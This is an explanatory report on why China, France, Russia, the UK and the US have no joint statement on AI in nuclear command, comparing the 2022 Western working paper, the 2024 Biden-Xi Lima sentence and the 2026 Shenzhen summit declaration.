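# Why the five nuclear-weapon states have no joint position on AI in nuclear command, and which smaller agreements stand in for one

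## The five nuclear-weapon states and AI in nuclear command

As of December 2026, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have never issued a joint statement on artificial intelligence (AI) in the command of their nuclear weapons, though smaller groups of them have. The three Western states pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear use, and the American and Chinese presidents affirmed a narrower version of the principle in November 2024. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* (2026) relays a South China Morning Post report that American, Chinese and Russian officials discussed the principle around the Shenzhen summit of November 2026. The declaration that the three leaders then issued does not mention AI. On nuclear matters, the leaders promised dialogue on reducing risks and reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war,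 as the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) describes.

Countries without nuclear weapons want more than this. At a meeting on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control over their weapons. Every nuclear-armed state boycotted the meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026).

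### Who the five are

The five get their special status from the main treaty on nuclear weapons, the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, whose text is on the website of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and only these five qualify. They are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council, hence the shorthand P5 (Russian officials tend to write N5).

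Four other countries have nuclear weapons: India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed having them. None of them can qualify as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, because the cut-off date is fixed and any amendment needs the votes of all five. A P5 text on AI would therefore not cover these four arsenals, even if all five signed it.

The NPT adds a bargain in which the other parties give up nuclear weapons and the five accept a duty under Article VI to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty's 191 parties meet every five years or so to review how it is working and try to agree on an outcome document. They work by consensus. Conference rules allow a two-thirds vote as a last resort, but the parties have never adopted a decision that way.

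*Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) distinguishes consensus from unanimity. Under consensus, a text passes when no state formally objects, even if some states dislike parts of it. A state can record its reservations in an explanation of vote, or "dissociate" itself from a paragraph and treat it as not binding on it. But a single objector can block a text, and some states now complain that this amounts to a de facto veto.

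The May 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an outcome document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The main dispute was over a paragraph on Iran. Wording on AI can therefore fail in this forum because of an unrelated dispute, since it is part of the same package.

### The P5 process

The five also have their own forum, the P5 process, which began on a British proposal with a conference in London in 2009. The Arms Control Association's *The Potential of the P5 Process* describes it as consultations among senior nuclear policy officials, at the rank of undersecretary or deputy minister, meant to reassure the world that the five took Article VI seriously. The United Kingdom took over the rotating chair from China in September 2025 and handed it to France in September 2026, according to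 the Cabinet Office's *UK-France Nuclear Steering Group Advances Progress Under Northwood Declaration* (2026).

The five states' dialogue has produced modest results. The documents in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *N5/P5 Conferences on Confidence Building and Nuclear Disarmament (CBND)* (2026) include joint statements, work on a shared glossary of nuclear terms and presentations of nuclear doctrine. Even this work has become harder since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the dialogue stalled, although the five have kept meeting. Experts discussed doctrine in Dubai in December 2024, and the British chair convened two further meetings.

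AI has had little place in any of this. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), a February policy brief that grew out of unofficial talks among experts from the five countries, says that the official process did not cover the link between AI and nuclear weapons. Fourteen months later, the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) noted that the P5 still had no structured talks on AI. It urged the British chair to start them, perhaps in a working group with technologists in the delegations.

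The format of the five states' meetings is part of the difficulty. The European Leadership Network's commentary calls it "a consultative forum, not a negotiating body", one that operates by consensus. Andrey Belousov, who led Russia's delegation to the 2026 review conference, told the Russian state outlet Sputnik that the five created the format for the NPT's agenda and settle the content of each meeting just beforehand (*Five Nuclear Powers May Hold Expert Meeting in NYC*, 2026). On that account, a chair who wants to discuss AI needs the consent of the other four each time. There is also no voting rule to override an objection, so any one state can block a joint statement.

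The five can still agree despite their hostility to one another. In 2016 they issued a joint statement reaffirming their moratoria on nuclear tests, and in 2019 they jointly opposed the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Relations were far worse by the 2026 conference, but *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five worked together there to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. In each case they either restated what they were already doing or protected their freedom of action.

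Whether the five could agree on a text about AI as easily is open to dispute. The Future of Life Institute thinks a short political declaration should be achievable, since the five have already made such statements singly or in small groups. But it also lists many obstacles, including the secrecy of nuclear systems, mutual distrust, the fear of losing a competitive edge, and a lack of clarity inside each government about how it might use AI in nuclear command. The last may be the most awkward for diplomats, because a government that has not settled its plans has good reason to avoid making promises about them.

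### From warning to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a state learns of an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends the order. Outsiders know little about the software in it. Most published lists of AI uses in NC3, including the Future of Life Institute's, describe possible uses, which readers can easily mistake for current ones. There is also far more public evidence about the United States than about the other four nuclear-weapon states.

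AI could help the satellites and radars that watch for missile launches by picking faint signals out of noise and merging data from many sensors into one picture. There is fairly good evidence of official interest. War on the Rocks' *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) reports that General Anthony Cotton, as head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, pointed to AI's potential to automate data collection, streamline processing and speed up sharing with allies. His statement about AI's potential does not establish that AI now runs on any warning sensor.

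*Assessment.* Next, people must judge whether the signal is an attack, a test, a space launch or a fault. AI could classify the object and compare it with earlier events, but it could also give a wrong answer with high confidence. No nuclear war has taken place since 1945, so developers who want to model one must rely on simulated data, and the Future of Life Institute warns that a system may behave unpredictably when real events differ from its training. Its brief recommends checking any AI warning against a separate source of information. Lora Saalman, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, wrote in February 2026 that both the United States and China showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and nuclear-related systems, as The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports. Such signs support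 an inference but do not show which step of the chain the software serves.

*Advice to the leader.* Officers and officials turn the assessment into a briefing with options. Software could help them by summarising intelligence, comparing courses of action and projecting their consequences. The technology already exists in related military work. In a 2026 interview with War on the Rocks, the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said that the Pentagon had used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in its operations in Iran. Its use in a nuclear briefing is an inference from that, but a plausible one. The Future of Life Institute points out that even if every state barred AI from nuclear command, the staff who brief a leader might still use it to gather their material. Material gathered with AI could then reach the leader without anyone having decided to put AI into NC3.

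*Decision.* A political leader decides whether to order the use of nuclear weapons. None of the five states has announced any role for AI in making this choice, and existing pledges address this step most directly. AI changes the time available to decide. The leader has longer to think if a machine finishes the analysis sooner, but that gain disappears if both sides use the speed to act faster, and each may come to leave more of the work to machines.

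Protected networks transmit the order to the forces. AI could watch those networks for intrusions, predict weak points and respond to attacks automatically. The evidence of actual work is firmest here. Scharre and Depp named cybersecurity for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as an area where the US Department of Defense was still making progress in 2026, while nuclear uses of AI as a whole were "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence and office work. This cyber defence protects the whole chain, including the links that carry warning data.

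In the execution stage, crews launch the missile or release the bomb. AI could in principle steer a delivery vehicle or take over some of the crew's tasks, but none of the five states has announced a role for it in releasing a nuclear weapon. In its brief, the Future of Life Institute proposes keeping autonomous weapons out of nuclear delivery and requiring an air gap, meaning no network connection, between the launch command and the systems that provide warning and advice.

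### What "human control" can mean

All of the smaller statements depend on the idea of human control, but the five states have not agreed on a definition of it. The phrase can have at least three meanings, and each requires something quite different of the system.

The narrowest commitment is that a person takes the final decision. The American and Chinese presidents used wording of this kind in 2024, when they spoke of human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". A state can keep this commitment while using AI for detection, assessment and advice.

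A more demanding meaning is that a person checks what the machine reports, which requires time, training and evidence from another source. Suppose a program mistakes a space launch for a missile attack, an officer passes the warning on, and a president orders retaliation. A human made the final decision, but nobody caught the error. The Future of Life Institute cites evidence that people come to trust automated systems too much and stop overriding them, so having an officer present does not ensure that the machine's reports are checked.

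Human control can also mean that a person is able to stop the machine. This matters most where software acts before people know about it, as with an automatic response to a cyberattack on a command network. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, one of the experts whose proposals The Straits Times describes, warns that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too fast for anyone to intervene.

Jiang also wants Washington and Beijing to agree on a definition, so that they do not use the same words to justify different degrees of machine autonomy. The longer debate on autonomous weapons suggests how hard that would be. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) recount that after more than ten years of talks, government experts were converging in 2025 on the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Most states endorsed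 it, but states still disagreed on whether existing law requires such control, and India and Israel questioned whether it would have to apply at the design stage as well as in use. Those talks mostly concern conventional weapons, which governments can discuss more freely than nuclear ones.

*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* argues against centring an agreement on human control, because errors can spread unnoticed through a complex system whether or not a person is in the loop. It instead proposes a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch, modelled on safety rules for nuclear power plants. This approach has the advantage of judging the system by its results, but each state would have to calculate the probability from secret data, and its rivals could not check it.

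### Statements, treaties and small groups

A treaty is legally binding. Governments usually have to ratify it, and a state that wants to leave must follow a formal procedure. To withdraw from the NPT, for example, a state must give three months' notice and explain which extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. A political statement needs no ratification and can take effect the day leaders issue it, but the next government can drop it just as quickly.

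The five have acknowledged this difference. In their 2016 statement on nuclear testing, they called their moratoria an example of responsible behaviour but stressed that these lacked the "permanent legally binding effect" that the test-ban treaty would have once in force. The treaty is still not in force. Chatham House notes that the United States has since threatened to resume testing and has accused Russia and China of carrying out tests.

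Treaties can also lapse, as New START, the last one limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, did in February 2026. But arms control treaties can provide for inspection, which is the hardest part for AI. Inspectors can count missiles and visit facilities, but an algorithm is invisible from outside, as the Future of Life Institute observes, and no nuclear power would want to show its command software to a rival. For now, a P5 text is much more likely to be a political statement than a treaty. The Institute suggests that leaders could issue a short statement as a follow-up to their January 2022 joint statement on avoiding nuclear war, and leave the technical detail to later talks.

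While all five cannot agree, two or three of them can make what diplomats and scholars call a minilateral commitment. Because fewer governments have to accept the wording, it can come sooner and go further, but it commits only those who make it. At a conference on 21 May 2026, for example, the United States, France and the United Kingdom issued a joint statement encouraging all five to enter multilateral talks on strategic stability, which means removing reasons to strike first or to build up arms. Flatoff and Kimball report that China's disarmament chief, Sun Xiaobo, had told the same conference three weeks earlier that China had no interest in such talks. On AI, the 2022 and 2024 commitments together cover all of the five except Russia, and only the United States has joined both.

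## The texts of the 2022 and 2024 statements on human control

The Western commitment is a clause of 25 words in a three-page conference paper. The American and Chinese commitment is a single sentence, which each government published in its own account of a meeting between their presidents. Because the texts are so short, single words settle questions such as whether a state may let software judge on its own that missiles are on the way.

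### The working paper of 2022

On 29 July 2022, three days before an NPT review conference opened in New York, the three Western states submitted a working paper. Governments use such papers to present their views to a conference. The other parties do not have to vote on them, and a paper commits only the states that submit it, and only politically.

In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), France, the United Kingdom and the United States listed practices for reducing nuclear dangers. They presented these as ways of carrying out the January 2022 statement by the leaders of all five states that nobody can win a nuclear war. In the same opening paragraph, they condemned Russia's "unprovoked and unlawful war of aggression" against Ukraine and told it to stop its "irresponsible and dangerous nuclear rhetoric", so Russia could hardly have signed the paper as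 written.

Human control is the seventh of the paper's nine items on risk reduction. The paper never mentions AI, which makes the pledge broader because it applies to any machine. A government could not escape it by arguing that its software is too simple to count as AI.

The item begins "Consistent with long-standing policy", so the three governments were restating a position rather than announcing a change in how they run their forces. Any automation they already accepted in 2022 is therefore presumably compatible with the pledge.

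The next words, "we will maintain", are a promise about the future with no end date. Most of the neighbouring items describe the present, such as the procedures the three states "continue to institute" to give leaders time to think. "We" refers only to the three states. Elsewhere in the paper they call on "all relevant states" to declare moratoria on nuclear testing, but the item on human control contains no such appeal. They come closest in the introduction to the list, where they offer to work with others on measures that the conference could endorse. The 2022 conference ended without an outcome document, so it did not endorse any measures.

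They promise to maintain "human control and involvement" but define neither term. The phrase most naturally means that a person must both be in charge and take part. A government that wanted to do less could cite only "involvement", which an officer might satisfy by passing along a message.

The pledge covers "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". Informing a decision includes the warning, assessment and advice that reach a leader, and executing it includes transmitting the order and releasing the weapon. The word "all" makes the pledge broad, but each government judges which actions are "critical". The text includes the decision itself only by implication. It would be perverse to keep humans in charge of everything before and after the decision and hand the decision to a machine, and American officials have always read the pledge as covering it. "Sovereign"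 presumably protects the independence of each state's choice, which matters to Britain and France as allies of a much larger nuclear power.

The United States has a national version of the same pledge in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out its nuclear policy. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* quotes Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, describing the pledge as keeping "a human in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to "initiate or terminate" nuclear use. Unlike the joint paper, the American version specifies that the president decides, and it also covers decisions to stop.

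Two other items in the paper bear on automation. The three states commit to procedures that give leaders "sufficient time" to inform themselves and weigh their options in a crisis, and they say that they keep their weapons under "persistent positive control" to prevent accidents and unauthorised detonations. The item on time is more relevant to AI, because a person with thirty seconds to approve a machine's conclusion has little control over it. But the three do not say how much time is sufficient, and that may depend more on the attacker's missiles than on their own procedures.

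### From a wide pledge to a narrow one

The United States first tried to get a much larger group of states to adopt the 2022 wording. In February 2023 it included the pledge in a political declaration on military AI, a non-binding set of good practices that any state could endorse. By November it had removed the pledge. Bonnie Jenkins, then the under secretary of state for arms control, told the United Nations that many states had welcomed it, but that the link between AI and nuclear weapons needed much more discussion. Lawfare quotes her as explaining that the US government did not want the pledge to become a "stumbling block". She did not name the states that had objected. By May 2024, 54 states had endorsed the shortened declaration, but China had not.

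Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* reports that in June 2023 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced that the United States would seek a global accord under which AI could never authorise nuclear use without a human in the decision loop. That November, Biden met Xi Jinping at Woodside in California. Unnamed sources had told the South China Morning Post to expect a pledge against AI in the control of nuclear warheads, but the two presidents made no such pledge and did not set up formal talks on the subject. Biden's aides said only that Sullivan would keep discussing it with Wang Yi, China's top diplomat.

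The analysis in Lawfare suggests several reasons for the failure. The two governments had hardly talked about military AI before. The United States had already made the pledge on its own, so it had nothing to give up in return for China's agreement. "Reactive devaluation", the tendency to think less of an offer because a rival is making it, may also have contributed. But having nothing to trade explains a delay at most, because a year later China accepted a version of the pledge although the United States still made no visible concession on nuclear command.

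On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a senior official in the State Department's arms control bureau, made the American request public and extended it to Russia. At an online briefing for journalists in the Asia-Pacific region, one asked him whether the speed of cyberattacks would force Washington to treat human decision-making differently in its talks with China. According to the transcript, the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024), he was unsure whether the question was about nuclear weapons, but he cited the commitment the United States had made with Britain and France. He said the United States would "welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation" and that such a statement would be welcome "in a P5 context".

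This was a direct American call for the other two nuclear-weapon states, China and Russia, to join, and it could have led to a statement by all five. But Dean made it in answer to a reporter and proposed no text or meeting. China's defence ministry did not immediately respond, according to The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*.

Dean described the existing pledge as a commitment that only a human being would make the decision on nuclear use, and added, "We would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI." He left out the pledge's reference to the actions that inform and execute that decision, perhaps only for brevity. But under his wording, China and Russia could have matched the Western pledge while promising less than the Western states had. China accepted the narrower version six months later.

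### Geneva, May 2024

Twelve days after Dean's briefing, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks on AI. At Woodside, Biden and Xi had called for such a meeting, and their foreign ministers had agreed to it in Beijing in late April. The Japan Times (2024) reported that each delegation had roughly nine officials.

The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists American participants from the White House and the departments of State and Commerce. It lists Chinese participants from the foreign ministry, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, and bodies responsible for science, planning, industry and the internet. The Chinese account, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated, gives much the same list. Neither government named a defence ministry or any military body, so the talks were an unlikely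 place to settle how nuclear forces use software. Neither account mentions nuclear weapons. The Americans complained of Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese of American technology restrictions, and they reached no agreement.

Press reports conflict on whether nuclear weapons came up in the Geneva talks. According to The Japan Times, officials on both sides stressed a shared desire to prevent a computer-triggered nuclear war. Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* (2024) relays the view that the talks probably did not cover nuclear decisions. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Tarun Chhabra, who co-led the American delegation, had told a conference in June that China did not agree with the American position. It also reported that China had rejected limits on AI in its nuclear forces at Geneva.

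Chhabra's account should count for most because he was in the room. However, the newspaper quotes him directly only on American policy and on his wish that all countries would sign up to it, and it paraphrases him on the Chinese refusal. He also described the policy in strict terms, saying that autonomous systems should not be "getting near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon". China could have declined that wording while sharing the general fear of a war started by a computer, in which case The Japan Times and The Washington Times would both be right.

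Sullivan (2026) recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the Geneva talks produced no significant results, although the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work. He writes that the sentence on nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate, though he told PBS it took nearly a year. In his account, Beijing was generally sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk. It also had to consider Moscow, which had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so a deal with Washington would expose a difference between China and Russia.

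In September 2024, two months before the deal, China declined to endorse a text from an international summit in Seoul that reused the 2022 wording. China may have objected to that wording because it was broader than the wording it later accepted in the deal. It may equally have preferred an agreement between two presidents to a text that others had drafted.

### The Lima statement, in two versions

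Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both men affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the English version that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), they "stressed" that need. The wording after the verb is identical in both texts, which strongly suggests that officials had agreed on it beforehand.

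"Affirmed" and "stressed" differ little in meaning. It matters more that neither government wrote "agreed", "committed" or "will". Affirming a need means accepting that something ought to happen, without promising to do it. The three Western states had made that promise by writing "we will maintain".

The Chinese-language text also differs slightly. Han and Yang's report on the meeting for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua gives the phrase as 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, roughly "should maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It has no separate verb for "stressed". The phrase closes a longer sentence about cooperation on AI, which ties it more closely to AI than in the English versions, where the nuclear point has its own sentence. Taken alone, the Chinese words could also mean keeping to a decision that humans control nuclear use, which would cover more than the decision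 to use the weapons. The foreign ministry's English translation uses the narrower meaning.

The two accounts differ more in the text around this sentence. In the American account, the leaders also affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, and stressed that both countries should develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's account includes none of this, only the need for more international cooperation and for "AI for good". The sentence on nuclear weapons is therefore the only point about military AI that both governments put in writing that day.

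Like the sentence in the 2022 paper, the 2024 sentence does not mention AI, so readers have to infer it from the context. Xinhua's two-sentence English item, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), added the reference, describing human control, "instead of AI", over the decision. This is good evidence of how Chinese state media understood the point, but the addition is in neither government's readout.

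American officials have described the Lima meeting in stronger terms than the readout does. Sullivan told reporters that evening that the leaders had "agreed" on human control and that the readout would state it as an agreement, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). In his later PBS interview, he said the two countries would ensure, as a matter of policy, that the decision was "never" handed over to an AI. The negotiators may well have meant that, but "ensure", "policy" and "never" are Sullivan's words, and China did not use them in its published account of the meeting.

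### What the two texts leave out

The 2022 pledge is broader than the Lima statement because it covers what happens before and after the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also firmer, because three governments promised to maintain human control, while the two presidents at Lima recognised the need for it. But the two texts share most of the same gaps.

Neither statement defines human control or provides a way to verify it. The three Western states did address verification elsewhere in the 2022 paper, where they asked for arms control treaties to be "reciprocal and verifiable" and promised more research on how to verify disarmament. AI is also much harder to verify than missiles, as Sullivan acknowledges.

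Neither group of states arranged a follow-up. The 2022 paper set no date for a review and no meeting where the states would report on the pledge. In Lima, Sullivan called the 2024 statement a foundation to build on. When a reporter asked what "further work" he had in mind, he said he was not predicting any further steps and that it would be up to China whether to take them.

The texts also have no expiry date and no rule about what happens when a government changes. Reporters in Lima asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Donald Trump, who had just won the American election, would carry out the agreement. "No, obviously not," he answered. The same question applies to the 2022 paper, because Britain and the United States have both changed governments since then, and whether the new governments consider themselves bound depends on what they say. If Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's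 description in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) is right, Trump reached his own understanding with Xi in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

### Four systems against two texts

To illustrate the difference in scope, suppose that a state bound by both texts, as the United States is on paper, is considering four imaginary systems. The verdicts below are interpretations of the wording, since no government has published a list of what it considers forbidden.

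The first case is a program that launches missiles automatically when sensors detect nuclear explosions at home and the leadership stops answering. The 2022 paper rules this out, because sending the launch order is plainly critical to executing a decision and no person takes part in it. The Lima statement also rules it out on any ordinary reading, since the machine decides. One possible defence is that the leader who switched the program on, perhaps weeks earlier, could claim to have made the decision then, because the Lima sentence does not specify when a human must decide. That defence fails under the 2022 wording, which also requires human control of the execution.

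The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". The Washington Times describes it as able to launch long-range missiles automatically if the country's leaders are dead or incapacitated, and as reportedly still in use. Neither the 2022 nor the 2024 statement applies to it, because Russia has not joined either one.

An early-warning classifier is software that labels a radar track as an attack, a test or a space launch. The Lima statement would let a state send that label straight to the president with nobody checking it, as long as the president then decides. The 2022 paper requires a human to control the assessment, because little could be more critical to informing a decision than a report that an attack is under way. Officers could still use the classifier if they can question its label. The phrase "control and involvement" leaves unclear whether one officer with a minute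 to spare and no second sensor to consult would satisfy the pledge.

Software that provides strike options is harder to judge. If it retrieves options that military planners wrote in advance, its work is probably not "critical" and the 2022 pledge barely applies. If it composes new options during a crisis and discards those it ranks low, the president chooses only from the options it kept, and the pledge would require staff to control that selection. The 2024 Lima statement permits both kinds of software and sets no minimum number of options or amount of time for the president's decision, though one could object that a president with one option and no time does not really control the decision.

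Finally, a strict reading of the 2022 paper would rule out missiles that guide themselves after a human has given the order, because flying to the target is part of executing the decision and nobody on the ground steers a ballistic missile in flight. The three governments cannot have meant to outlaw their own missiles, which have steered themselves for decades, and the phrase "consistent with long-standing policy" supports the sensible reading that ordinary guidance is allowed. Software that could choose a different target in flight would probably break the 2022 pledge. Under Lima, it would depend on whether a new target amounts to a new decision to use a nuclear weapon.

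| System | 2022 working paper | Lima statement, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic launch | Ruled out | Ruled out, unless switching the system on counts as the decision |
| Early-warning classifier | Permitted if people control the assessment; unclear how much checking this takes | Permitted, even if nobody checks the result |
| Generator of strike options | Unclear; depends on whether its work is "critical" and how far staff control it | Permitted |
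| Missile guidance after the order | Permitted; probably ruled out if the software can choose a new target | Permitted; unclear if the software can choose a new target |

The two texts diverge most over the classifier and the options generator, which are close to uses that have interested militaries. The Lima statement most clearly prohibits automatic launch, a role that none of the five states has announced for AI. Six months before Lima, *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (Keaten, 2024) quoted the analyst Paul Scharre calling strict human control over nuclear weapons "a low bar to clear" for an agreement on military AI. He was right about the substance, at least of the version that the two presidents adopted. Sullivan accepts that the agreement may look like low-hanging fruit, but says that nothing is easy to agree with the Chinese government on weighty security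 matters. He valued the agreement because it showed that the two countries could agree on any AI risk at all while competing so hard.

### Who has joined which text

Strictly speaking, nobody signed either text. Three governments submitted the working paper together, and two presidents affirmed the Lima sentence.

| Text | China | France | Russia | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
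| 2022 working paper | | Joined | | Joined | Joined |
| Lima statement, 2024 | Joined | | | | Joined |

An empty cell means only that the state is not a party to that text, not that it rejects human control. France and Britain had no part in the Lima meeting, but their 2022 pledge already implies everything in the Lima sentence. The Lima sentence does not imply all of the 2022 pledge, so China has accepted human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons but has not, in either text, accepted it over the actions that inform and execute that decision.

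The four therefore agree only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and no single document has all four names on it. If all five states issued a joint statement copying the Lima sentence, these four would commit to nothing new in substance, but Russia would be making its first commitment of this kind alongside any of the others.

### Promise and practice

The exact wording of the statements is good evidence of what governments promised. France would break a published pledge in the 2022 paper if it connected a warning system directly to its missiles, but China would not break the 2024 Lima statement if it let software assess an incoming attack with nobody checking.

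Both texts are weak evidence of what the governments do in practice. Each uses the verb "maintain", which presupposes that humans are already in control. Only the governments' own word supports this, though they may well be telling the truth. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI, but that he worried about the long-term danger of two nuclear powers being unable to agree on anything in this area. If he was right, the 2024 statement could have been sincere without changing any procedure in either country.

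The absence of a pledge is no better as evidence. In the article that reported China's refusal at Geneva, The Washington Times noted that nobody knew how China would use AI in nuclear command. Five months after that article, in November 2024, Xi affirmed the principle of human control in China's first such statement with the United States. When a reporter asked Sullivan whether Beijing's position had changed and how it had got there, he said he could not speak to China's decision-making.

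## Official readouts and press reports of the 2026 Shenzhen summit

Officials reportedly discussed a statement similar to the short Lima sentence before the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, but the three presidents' declaration dealt with the United Nations, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war. If Russia had accepted even the Lima sentence there, all five states would have been on record in favour of human control, though not in one document.

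### The talks before the summit

On 11 November 2026, eight days before the leaders met, the Hong Kong newspaper South China Morning Post cited unnamed sources in a report on the preparations. It said that American, Chinese and Russian officials had spent weeks trying to agree on an agenda and protocol, and that their talks might lead to a commitment to control the use of AI in nuclear arsenals. According to the report, the war in Ukraine and the denuclearisation of the Korean peninsula had largely dropped off the list of likely topics, and officials had turned to subjects on which they might agree, above all the role of AI in nuclear command and control. VietTimes' *Ông Trump, ông Tập và ông Putin có thể cùng bàn cách* gives a long account of the report in Vietnamese.

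China wanted the United States to discuss Ukraine directly with Moscow, and Korea directly with Pyongyang. The United States kept pressing for three-way arms control, which China has long refused. According to one source, China offered to discuss nuclear transparency instead, as something more limited than full strategic stability talks. Transparency usually means telling rivals something about the size, purpose or readiness of one's forces, but the source did not specify what China would disclose.

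The offer was close to what Washington had already asked for. *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026) quotes Christopher Yeaw, the American assistant secretary of state for arms control, as saying in April that the United States had given Russia, China and the P5 detailed proposals for first steps. He named transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing, but not AI. Diplomats could not confirm that anyone had delivered a written proposal.

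One of the newspaper's sources called AI in nuclear command a relatively safe choice for the summit, old and unoriginal but easy to achieve and in line with earlier policy. That was true for the United States and China, which had affirmed the principle at Lima, but not for Russia. The newspaper described Russia as more cautious than China about formal limits and opposed to commitments that might restrict its military freedom of action.

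It is unclear how far the talks got. VietTimes and Lianhe Zaobao's *中俄美据报争取在APEC会谈前 敲定核武领域AI议程* both relay reports that working-level teams discussed AI in key weapons systems and a possible joint statement against nuclear war. Diário de Notícias' *China, EUA e Rússia negoceiam acordo sobre uso de IA* also lists a commitment to human control over nuclear use among the proposals being discussed. VietTimes attributes that idea to Heather Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, who thought it a possible outcome. Diário de Notícias may therefore have presented an analyst's forecast as a proposal under discussion. None of these accounts quotes a draft.

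Williams thought advance notice of missile launches would be the easiest substantive result. China had drawn criticism in July for testing a submarine-launched missile without giving other countries the customary notice. The newspaper also mentioned a possible ban on cyberattacks or AI-enabled attacks against nuclear command systems, but considered it less likely.

Officials confirmed much less than this in public. Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said only that the three governments were in contact about a meeting, and that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said "a broad range of issues is possible". Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026) notes that Peskov had previously said that Russia was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament but that China opposed putting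 it on the agenda. His statement supports the newspaper's account of China's refusal of arms talks, but its claims about AI rest only on unnamed sources.

News outlets in at least five countries repeated the story within days, but they all relied on the same article, so their reports don't corroborate the story.

The newspaper's record on this subject is mixed. In November 2023, Patrick, Magnier and Wang's *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons* also cited unnamed sources, and the pledge it predicted was never made. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) noted that other reports had mentioned only a Chinese wish for wider dialogue on AI, which was closer to what happened. The 2026 article says that a deal in 2023 was very close and collapsed at the last minute, which may be true but is also what people would say if their forecast had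 been wrong.

The sources were more accurate in 2026. The leaders did issue a joint statement against nuclear war, and their declaration does not mention Ukraine or Korea. The sentence on nuclear war was easy to predict, since all five states had used it in 2022. The sources still probably knew what officials were discussing, but this does not show that those officials were close to a text on AI.

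### The Declaration toward Peace

Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met for about an hour and a half on 19 November. Each government published the resulting "Declaration toward Peace", and the journalist Ozimek found the versions similar, differing mainly in the order of the names. All three have the same four points, so there is no real doubt about what the leaders agreed to publish. The Chinese version appears in Global Times' *Full text* (2026), the White House version in Human Events' *Trump, Putin, Xi release 4-point Declaration toward Peace following trilateral meeting*, and the Kremlin's Russian text in Nakanune.ru's *Россия, Китай и США договорились не развязывать ядерную войну* (2026).

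The last two sentences cover nuclear weapons. In the first, the leaders "reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a formula Ronald Reagan used in 1984 and a joint American and Soviet statement repeated in 1985. In the second, they promised that their countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

"Will conduct" is firmer than any verb in the Lima statement, but Croucher (2026) observes in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that the dialogue has no date, venue or agenda. The sentence promising the dialogue does not mention disarmament, although Human Events describes it as a commitment to more talks about nuclear disarmament. Lotz (2026) confirms in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* that the declaration sets no reductions and no timetable for negotiating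 them.

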